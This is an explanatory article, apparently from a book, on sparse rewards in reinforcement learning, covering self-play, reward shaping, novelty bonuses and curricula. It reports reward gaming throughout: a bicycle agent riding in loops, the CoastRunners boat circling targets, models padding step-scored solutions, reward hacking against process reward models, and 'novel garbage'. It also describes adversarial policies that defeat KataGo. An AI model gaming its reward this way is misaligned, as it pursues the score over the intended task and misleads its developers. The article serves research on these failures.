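A Rubik's Cube has nearly all the features that make Go learnable. A program can check whether the cube is solved, simulate every turn, restart at will and give up after 100 turns. In Go, though, a beginner can beat another beginner, who also makes mistakes, while the cube is no easier for a beginner. Only one of its about 43 quintillion arrangements counts as solved, so random turns almost never solve a scrambled cube and the reward is sparse. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, has the same problem.

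A designer could make the solver compete against its own past attempts. This works if the attempts have different scores, such as the number of moves in each solution, because one can then beat another. If every attempt fails and scores zero, they all tie, and the solver still has nothing to learn from. Perfect rules and a fast simulator are therefore not enough to prevent sparse rewards, and Go avoids the problem because the player faces an equal opponent.

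### When beating the last opponent isn't progress

A learner gets frequent rewards from playing an equal opponent, but it can keep winning without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to a new version that always plays paper. That version loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, yet after three updates the program is playing rock again. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network, but every new version in this cycle would pass that test.

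The safe strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each option a third of the time. A learner can approach it by responding to all its past opponents instead of only the latest one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealised forms of self-play provably reach strategies that no opponent can exploit. It also cites an argument that cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors matter less in games like Go as players improve, which would make ordinary self-play safe at high levels.

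StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time on a partly hidden map, is harder to learn from wins and losses alone. Two players acting at random would rarely destroy each other's bases, so equal strength alone would produce few decisive games. Strategies also form cycles. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a careful defence can beat the early attack, and the investor can outgrow the careful defender.

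DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached StarCraft's top human rank, Grandmaster, in 2019, did not learn the game from wins and losses alone. It began by imitating recorded human games, which gave it workable strategies before reinforcement learning started. It then trained in a league of current and past versions, some of which had the sole task of finding weaknesses in the others, so a new version had to do more than beat its immediate predecessor. AlphaStar's success with these methods doesn't prove that human games are indispensable.

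Programs don't always need human examples to learn games with hidden information. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points to DeepNash, a later program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see what each other's pieces are. Its learning method aims directly at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

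KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so they started it against earlier, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman.

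The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo does not detect in time. More search helps only partly, since the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several leading Go programs. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary, so even at this level of play there is a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

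The attack on rings doesn't rely on the scoring trick that an earlier adversary used. That adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while Tromp–Taylor scoring still favoured the adversary. The researchers discovered the attack on rings only after they had blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including one that KataGo's developer had already adopted, which was to start a small share of training games from positions with dangerous rings of stones. The updated program defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

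The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence helped, but the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.

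The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining local patterns, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The new program still lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share. This explanation rests on ruling out an alternative and isn't yet proven, but Tesauro had warned in 1995 that self-play in games without dice could produce a terrible strategy that still works when played against itself.

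Training against a wider range of attacks might help, but finding them takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method of searching for weaknesses without training an adversary, which could reduce the computing needed.

The reward didn't cause any of these defeats. The rules scored every lost ring correctly, and KataGo learned to handle particular ring positions once people added them to its training. A program with a clear objective gets a correct score for every game it plays, but it may not play the games that expose its mistakes.

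## Adding rewards for intermediate progress

A program learning Go gets a useful result from every game because it plays an equal opponent. An agent looking for an exit or repairing software has no such opponent and may fail thousands of times in a row. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which rewards partial progress as well as success. The learner receives r + F, where r is the original reward and F is a bonus or penalty for the latest step. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that experts typically design such rewards by trial and error.

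### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

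A boat in the video game CoastRunners did much the same. Players are meant to finish a race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent, trained on the score, that found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. The targets came with the game, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, and notes that they changed which behaviour earned the most reward.

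### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the number of moves left to the exit. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

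In the three-by-three maze, the start is four moves from the exit and the square to its right is three moves away. A naive bonus might give a reward of 1 for every move closer to the exit and 0 for every other move. An agent that keeps stepping right and then back would collect 1 per round trip, or 500 in a thousand moves, while the reward for reaching the exit is only 1.

If the two squares instead have potentials of −4 and −3, and γ = 1, stepping right gives a bonus of −3 − (−4) = +1 and stepping back gives −4 − (−3) = −1. The bonuses for the round trip add up to 0, however often the agent repeats it. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the intuition behind the theorem is that, without discounting, the bonuses around any loop must add up to zero.

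Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general result by adding up the bonuses over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on, leaving only the first and last potentials (a telescoping sum). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because every attempt begins at s₀. If the last potential is zero, every attempt from the same start gets the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so the policy with the highest return stays the same.

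The potential must therefore be zero wherever an attempt stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. Grześ shows what can go wrong otherwise, using an agent that can step into either of two final states. One gives no reward of its own but has a potential of 1,000. The other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent's current state has a potential of 0 and γ is 0.9, the agent receives 900 in total for entering the first state and 109 for entering the second, so it learns to prefer the first. Setting both final potentials to zero brings the totals back to 0 and 100.

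### Safe bonuses can still mislead a beginner

The theorem is about which policy is best, and a learner can still be slow to find it. In the maze, the pit is two moves from the exit as measured on the grid, but an attempt ends there, so its potential has to be 0 instead of −2. The shortest routes to the exit and the pit then pay as follows:

| Route from the start | Bonus at each step | Total bonus | Original reward | Total |
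|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, up, up (exit) | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Up, up (pit) | +1, +3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The exit is still better by exactly 1, as the theorem requires. But the step into the pit yields 3 immediately, while the last step to the exit yields only 2, including the reward. An agent that has tried only a few moves may therefore favour the pit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses this effect of zero final potentials in navigation tasks where the agent can reach a goal or fall into lava.

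Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping also depends on the learner's initial value estimates and the task's own rewards. They derive a way to make the bonus more effective by adding the same constant to every state's potential, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged.

### Moving a late reward to the steps that caused it

RUDDER, a method that Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, derives intermediate rewards from past attempts, so no designer has to write them. It trains a neural network to predict an attempt's final return from the states and actions so far. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end accounts for any remaining error. This is known as return redistribution.

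In the corridor where only the first of 20 doors matters, the prediction starts at 0.5 and jumps to 1 if the agent chooses the right door, so that choice earns +0.5. The wrong door earns −0.5, and the other 19 choices earn nothing because they don't change the prediction. The rewards add up to the original return minus the initial 0.5, by the same cancellation as before, so the best policy stays the same. With these rewards, there is no longer a reason for a policy-gradient update to reinforce the irrelevant choices.

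The network can learn these predictions only if some attempts succeed and others fail. In the corridor where all 20 choices must be right, almost every attempt would fail, so the network would predict a return close to 0 everywhere. Return redistribution therefore helps with delayed rewards but does little for sparse ones. Language-model developers now often spread a final score over earlier steps in a similar way, using a critic network that estimates the value of an unfinished attempt.

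### Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model applies the same idea to written reasoning by scoring each step as well as the final answer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the approach well known with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They hired people to label the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or unclear, and trained a model to predict the labels. This model picked the best of many solutions to a problem more reliably than a model trained only on whether final answers were right. The researchers didn't use its scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. Models trained mainly on final answers have since achieved much better results in mathematics.

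Labelling steps by hand is slow, so later researchers automated it. A program continues the solution many times from each step and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after the third step but only one of eight after the fourth, the fourth step probably contains a mistake. The method needs an answer key and a model that sometimes succeeds. In the corridor with 20 necessary choices, nearly every random continuation fails even after a correct first choice, so the labels would almost never show that the choice was correct.

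While developing DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, but decided against using them for large-scale training. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. Labels from models weren't reliable enough, and labels from people were too expensive to collect at scale. They also reported that training against a process reward model inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model to prevent this took more computing and complicated the process. They still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers.

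Step scores can also recreate the problem in the bicycle example. If every correct step earns points, a model can earn more by padding its solution with obvious but true statements. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) cites research in which adding up step scores often made training collapse. One remedy is to score a solution by its worst step, since padding can't raise that score.

Zhang's survey found that the difficulty of checking intermediate steps is widespread. Of 42 papers on credit assignment that it examined in full, 32 proposed methods that explicitly address this difficulty.

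### Paying for each passed check

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used tests instead of a learned scorer. They trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal, for example finding and repairing a fault in a program. Each task came with a set of automatic checks that ran after the attempt. An attempt that passed P checks earned

r = P / 20

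so seven passed checks were worth 0.35. The median task had four checks and the largest about 35. The reward still arrived only at the end, and a critic spread the credit over earlier steps. Because each check counted only once, the model couldn't earn more by passing it repeatedly.

Yang and colleagues based the reward on the number of checks passed instead of the percentage because they had tried to make each check represent a similar amount of work. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task earned 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy one earned 0.1, even though both are 50%.

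After 110 updates, the model solved 64.0% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate test set, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward had improved only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because that run used a different starting model and different training tasks. They also tried the new reward with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task instead of using a critic. The model solved 51.7% of the test tasks after both 10 and 20 updates, and its training reward showed no upward trend, so the more detailed reward was evidently not enough to produce the full improvement.

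Basing the reward on the number of checks passed also encouraged the model to make longer attempts so that it could pass more of them. In experiments with a smaller model, attempts kept getting longer. In the main run, they roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21 commands or other tool calls, and then levelled off. The researchers also used another model to screen out tasks with weak checks or shortcuts, since a poor check would reward work that didn't accomplish the task.

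### Penalties and partial credit

Li and Shi argue that a program can usually detect a bad move more reliably than it can confirm progress. Their method checks each action against fixed rules. It penalises forbidden actions, such as commands that destroy files, and gives credit for required ones, such as verifying a condition before acting. It also keeps the usual reward for completing the task.

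One experiment tested the penalties on terminal tasks by training a four-billion-parameter model five times with them and five times without. With penalties, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of four, so it didn't avoid penalties by becoming passive. The penalties didn't improve the success rate, which was about 10% with them and 12% without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

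In a separate experiment, Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalties for breaking rules. The success rate fell to zero in every run because an agent could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

They also tested credits for progress, which can help when every attempt in a group fails. If O is an attempt's outcome, M its progress score and β the weight on progress, the variance of the combined reward within a group is

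Var(O + βM) = Var(O) + β² Var(M) + 2β Cov(O, M).

If all the attempts fail, O is the same for each, so the first and last terms are zero. The model can still learn from the group if some attempts made more progress than others.

Rewarding intermediate progress worked for proofs in algebra. The proof-checking program Lean verified each step, and the model received a reward whenever the number of unproved goals fell. A four-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 when it was rewarded only for complete proofs. A 30-billion-parameter model took 5.4 rounds with progress rewards and 8.5 without them, and three of the five runs without them broke down. A gentler training algorithm prevented the breakdowns, but those runs took 19.2 rounds.

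The same idea failed on software repair, where the progress score was the share of hidden tests passed. No attempt passed any tests, so the progress scores were all the same, as the outcomes were. Li and Shi recommend sampling some attempts before training to see whether their progress scores differ. They also report that the large gains in their first single runs disappeared when they repeated the experiments.

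### Asking a model how far the work has got

Where there are no tests for partial progress, a general-purpose model can estimate it. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate an attempt on a 20-point scale, then average all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 12 and 40% to 15, the score is 13.2. These finer scores can separate attempts that would tie if each were scored by its most likely rating.

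To test the scores as rewards, researchers trained a robot-control model on a simulated task with a ketchup bottle. A vision model estimated the robot's progress at every step from images of each attempt, and the training program added a multiple of this estimate to the ordinary reward. Over five runs, the robot learned about 1.8 times as efficiently as with the ordinary reward alone, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. On mathematics problems, adding a score for the quality of the reasoning reduced the number of training steps by only about 10%.

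The robot's bonus depended on its total progress, not on the change since the previous step, so it was not potential-based. A robot that hovered just short of the goal could keep collecting the bonus. The higher success rate suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in this experiment, but the theorem doesn't rule it out on other tasks.

A model's estimate can also rise when an attempt is active but not making progress. On terminal tasks, Kwok and colleagues measured how consistently the scores rose from one step to the next, with 1 meaning that they always rose. The average was 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones. Some failed attempts probably made progress before going wrong, but the gap is so small that a rising score is weak evidence of eventual success.

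### Someone has to recognise progress

The ideal potential for each state would be its true value under the best policy. Without randomness, the best move would then earn a reward of exactly 0 and every worse move would earn a negative reward, so an agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew all those values would already have solved the task. Murphy cites a proof that, for a learner with a separate estimate for each state, potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the designer's potentials as the learner's initial value estimates.

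The guess can be poor even in simple tasks. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* notes that designers of navigation tasks usually base the potential on a distance that ignores walls, so it can reward an agent for walking into a dead end. Better guesses require more knowledge. Yang and colleagues used checks matched to each task's requirements, and Li and Shi used rules for good and bad actions. A model acting as judge relies on what it learned in training to recognise progress. RUDDER doesn't need this knowledge in advance, but it needs examples of success before it can work out what led to them. When no one can tell which partial results are promising and no attempt has yet succeeded, these methods have no basis for an intermediate reward.

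## Rewarding the search for novelty

An agent can learn something from a failed attempt, even if no one can recognise progress, when the training program rewards it for reaching situations it hasn't met before. Such a bonus is an intrinsic reward, meaning that the program computes it from the agent's own experience. The task's own reward is then called extrinsic. The agent trains on a weighted sum of the two:

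r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

where β sets how much novelty counts. In a maze whose exit the agent has never found, the extrinsic reward is 0 on every square, but the intrinsic reward is higher on unfamiliar squares and draws the agent towards them.

### Three measures of novelty

The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

r_intrinsic = 1/√N(s)

A count-based bonus rewards an agent for visiting a state and shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Unlike a potential-based bonus, it can change which policy is best, but this distortion fades as the agent revisits states and the bonus shrinks.

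Counting visits works badly in video games, where exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate called the pseudo-count. A model estimates the probability ρ of the current screen from the screens so far, then trains on that screen once and estimates its probability again as ρ′. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). If the probability rises from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen is nearly new. If it rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99.

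Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) used prediction error instead:

r_intrinsic = ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ is a list of features that a neural network extracts from the next screen, and φ̂ is a second network's prediction of those features from the current screen and the agent's action. Predictions are usually poor in unfamiliar places, so the bonus is high there. The researchers trained the first network to work out which action the agent had taken between two screens. This encourages it to extract features the agent can influence and ignore irrelevant background movement.

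In random network distillation, the prediction task is arbitrary. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, define the bonus as

r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

where f is a network with random weights that never change. Its output means nothing, but it is always the same for the same screen. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce this output on the screens the agent has seen, so its error is small on familiar screens and large on unfamiliar ones. The researchers checked this with handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

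### A television that never gets boring

Rewarding prediction error has a well-known flaw, the noisy-television problem. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ladosz, Weng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an agent that has a television and a remote control. Each button press brings up a new random picture. The agent can never learn to predict the next one, so the bonus never fades and the agent keeps pressing.

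Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. In their tests, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent standing at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the neighbouring room. The agent that earned a bonus for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

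Random network distillation avoids this problem because f̂ predicts a fixed function of the current screen, not a future that depends on chance. But an endless supply of unfamiliar pictures could still keep the prediction error high for a long time. A count-based bonus would also stay high if it treated each picture as a new state.

### Montezuma's Revenge

DQN, an early deep Q-learning program, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that DQN and several later programs without novelty bonuses scored 2,500 or less in Montezuma's Revenge, even with up to 22 billion frames of play. Random network distillation, which adds a novelty bonus, averaged 8,152 after about 2 billion frames, compared with a human average of 4,753.

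Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without showing them the score. These agents still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. To see new rooms, they had to stay alive and collect keys, so they earned points as a by-product.

The novelty bonus was less useful for long-term plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate points for opening easier doors. The bonus wasn't large enough to make up for those points. Once the agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in their experience.

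*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) combined random network distillation with a second bonus for screens that are new within the current attempt. The agent learns 32 policies that give novelty different weights and discount future rewards at different rates, and a controller favours the policies that score best in the current game. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, and it averaged 9,352 points in Montezuma's Revenge. A comparison program with a similar controller but no novelty bonus scored 3,000 there. But the comparison program outscored Agent57 in most of the 57 games, so the bonus lowered scores where exploration was easy.

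Later agents needed less training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 after 90 billion frames with a newer agent, MEME, after 1 billion. MEME scored higher in some games, such as Bank Heist, and much lower in others, such as Alien.

### Returning before exploring

A fading bonus can also make an agent abandon a promising route, a problem Ecoffet and colleagues call detachment. In their example, an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the west maze, then happens to wander into the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still earn a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, and the neural network may have forgotten how to get there. A related problem, derailment, occurs when an agent tries to return to a distant place while still making random moves, and one of those moves prevents it from getting there.

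Their program, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached and the best route it has found to each. Because nearly every screen is different, it groups similar screens into cells. The first version shrank each screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels and treated screens with the same small picture as one cell. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
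2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, using up to 100 mostly random actions in the Atari experiments.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one is shorter or scores more.

The easiest way to return is to restore a saved state of the game. This produces fixed sequences of button presses, which would fail if the game behaved slightly differently. So in a second phase, the program trains a neural network to imitate its best routes while the game sometimes repeats actions at random.

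*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) also tested a version that learns to return to a cell by playing, so it doesn't need saved states. Some versions used domain knowledge (information specific to the game) to define cells by the character's room and position, the level, and the keys the character held.

| Program | Average score | Domain knowledge? | Restored saved states in training? |
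|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and similar programs | 2,500 or less | no | no |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | no | no |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | no | no |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | no | yes |
| Go-Explore, playing its way back | 97,728 | yes | no |
| Go-Explore, with domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | yes | yes |

The highest score exceeds the human record of 1.2 million. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, Agent57's tests were easier and mostly free of random disturbances, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A physical robot can't restore a saved state, although it can often train in a simulator first.

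An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives better evidence for the method itself. The arm earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct one of four shelves. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count bonus, using the same cells as Go-Explore, also found none. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves in a fiftieth as many frames. The trained policies then succeeded in 99% of trials.

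### Did the bonuses work elsewhere?

Many early successes came from a single game, and studies used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) therefore added each bonus to the same algorithm, Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and trained for 200 million frames. Average scores on that game were 780 with only occasional random actions and no bonus, 2,796 with Pathak's bonus, 5,028 with one form of pseudo-count and 5,199 with random network distillation.

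In six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses gave no visible advantage. In Gravitar, the program without a bonus scored 1,999 and the best one with a bonus scored 1,442. Across 60 games, losses in some games offset gains in a few others. Tuning two of the bonuses on five easier games instead hardly changed the overall result. Training for a billion frames didn't help either.

One possible explanation is that Rainbow already makes good use of rare rewards by replaying important experiences more often. The test also wasn't entirely fair to random network distillation, because it left out other techniques used in the original method. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that those techniques had been critical to the method's performance. Even so, success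 in Montezuma's Revenge was a poor guide to success elsewhere.

### Searching without an objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later worked on Go-Explore, had proposed dropping the objective altogether. Their method, novelty search, is a form of artificial evolution. It makes small random changes to a population of controllers and normally keeps the ones whose behaviour differs most from what has come before. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among current and archived behaviours:

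novelty(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, xₖ)]

In their best-known experiment, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze, and its behaviour was defined as the place where it ended up. The maze was deceptive because dead ends came close to the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. Evolution that favoured robots ending nearer to the goal usually got stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search stopped rewarding robots for ending in a dead end once others had been there, and it found the goal in almost every run.

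The result shows that selecting robots by their distance to a goal can be worse than ignoring the goal, at least in a deceptive maze. But the experiment had two advantages. The walls limited the number of different places where a robot could end up, and the researchers could recognise the solution because they still checked whether a robot had reached the goal, even though they didn't use the goal to select robots.

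### Exploration bonuses for language models

Language models could also benefit from exploration, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate their answers on a few familiar approaches. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus to answers to which the model assigns a low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. *ExTra* (2026) compares a numerical summary of each answer with those of earlier answers to the same question, and gives a bonus only if the new answer is correct.

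In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) tested whether such a bonus improves mathematical reasoning. They measured novelty with random network distillation on the model's internal activations and, like *ExTra*, rewarded it only in correct answers. Rewarding novelty in all answers had made training unstable, because the model could get more reward by producing what they call "novel garbage".

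Adding the bonus directly to the model's reward slightly lowered its accuracy. The researchers then trained two copies of the model separately. The first, the explorer, received the bonus. A program kept its correct solutions, discarded any that were too long or repetitive, and chose the shortest remaining solution to each problem. The second copy, the student, learned to imitate these solutions and then trained on correctness alone. The full method repeated this over several rounds with several explorers. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem:

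| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4% | 61.1% | 28.0% |
| Correctness reward only | 45.6% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| Correctness reward plus novelty bonus | 45.1% | 62.2% | 29.2% |
| Separate explorers and student | 51.8% | 66.5% | 34.8% |

The loss from adding the bonus directly is small, but it appeared in all three models. Separating the two jobs produced a much larger gain with no more reinforcement-learning updates than the other methods used. It also beat ordinary training that ran four times as long.

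In a test with the smallest model on one set of competition problems, the method beat ordinary training only when it included the filter. It scored 52.8% with the filter, compared with 50.1% for ordinary training. A student that imitated unfiltered solutions scored 49.8% after further training. Each problem has only one correct answer, but with a very large novelty bonus, the explorer gave an average of nearly 24 different final answers per problem.

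When only correct answers can earn a novelty bonus, the bonus can't help a language model find its first success on a question, because failed answers earn nothing. Such bonuses mainly preserve variety among the correct answers that the model can already produce. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, agents earned novelty bonuses long before they scored any points.

### New arguments and good arguments

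Novelty was a useful guide in Montezuma's Revenge because it was hard to achieve, since the character had to avoid hazards such as skulls to reach new rooms. Novelty is much easier to achieve in writing. A model asked for a new argument about free will can claim that freedom is a property of prime numbers. This argument would probably score well for novelty, and so would a string of random words. A model can produce such text endlessly, just as a noisy television can keep showing new images.

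A novelty score can also miss the originality that matters. Punjwani and Goldblum found that more varied wording didn't necessarily mean better reasoning, since a model can rephrase the same solution. In philosophy, changing one premise might rescue an argument while leaving the text almost the same, so a program that compares whole texts could treat the improved version as a repeat. It could also score a centuries-old argument as new because the model's archive doesn't contain it.

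Novelty can still help find candidates. Suppose a model writes 1,000 essays about free will, and 950 of them repeat the same few positions. A program that groups similar essays could give a philosopher one essay for each common position, along with the 50 unusual essays. The philosopher would have much less to read, but would still have to decide which arguments were good.

To train on such essays automatically, developers need another score for quality. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) leaves open how to encourage exploration without verifiable rewards while limiting reward hacking. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries scoring answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, with an optional bonus for novelty. The bonus favours answers whose internal representations differ from those of other answers to the same prompt, but only the rubric can favour a good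 answer over one that is merely unusual.

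## Starting closer to success

A novelty bonus makes an agent search more widely for its first success. A training program can instead make that success easier to reach without changing what counts as success in the original task. For example, it can start attempts one move from the goal.

### Turning a miss into a hit

Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to a target on a table and receives −1 at every step until the box gets there. In one attempt, the box stops 20 centimetres to the left of the target. Every step earns −1, so the attempt scores no better than one in which the arm never touches the box. But the same pushes would have succeeded if the target had been 20 centimetres further left.

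*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) bases a training method on this observation. The program stores each attempt twice, once with the real target and once with the target changed to the place where the box stopped. In the second copy, the last step gets 0 instead of −1, so the attempt counts as a success. The policy takes the target as an input, so the second copy teaches it how to push a box to that place. After misses in many directions, the arm can push the box to many places, and it starts to hit the real targets too. The method needs an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions that the agent took while pursuing a different goal.

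The researchers tested three simulated tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the same algorithm solved none of them, and adding a count-based novelty bonus led to only some progress on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, though sliding required training on both the real target and substitute targets taken from places the puck passed later in the attempt. A physical robot then succeeded at lifting in two of five trials, and in all five after further training with random errors in the box's position.

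Rewarding the arm for moving the box closer to the target didn't work, with or without relabelling. In some experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

Relabelling works only if a program can identify a goal that the final state satisfies. For the box, that goal is the position where it ended up. A program could also relabel a failed 900-word essay about free will as a success at writing 900 words, but this would only teach the model to control length. To relabel the essay as a good argument for some other conclusion, someone would first have to recognise that it was a good argument.

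### Moving the start back

For the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues also started half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) made such head starts systematic with a backward curriculum, which requires a demonstration (a recorded example of success). The agent first starts just before the end of the recording. Once it succeeds often enough from there, the program moves the starting point back a little and repeats this until the agent starts where the task normally begins.

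The agent would start at the last of the corridor's 20 pairs of doors and need two attempts on average to choose correctly. It would then start at the 19th pair, already knowing which door to choose at the 20th. If one success is enough to learn each choice, the whole corridor takes about 40 attempts instead of about a million. Salimans and Chen tested an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm on a task of the same form. Training time grew with the square of the number of choices, whereas without the demonstration it grew exponentially.

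They then applied the method to Montezuma's Revenge, where random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. The agent began one jump away from the first key, then halfway up the ladder below it, then on the far side of the skull. The program moved the starting point back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recording's score from that point on.

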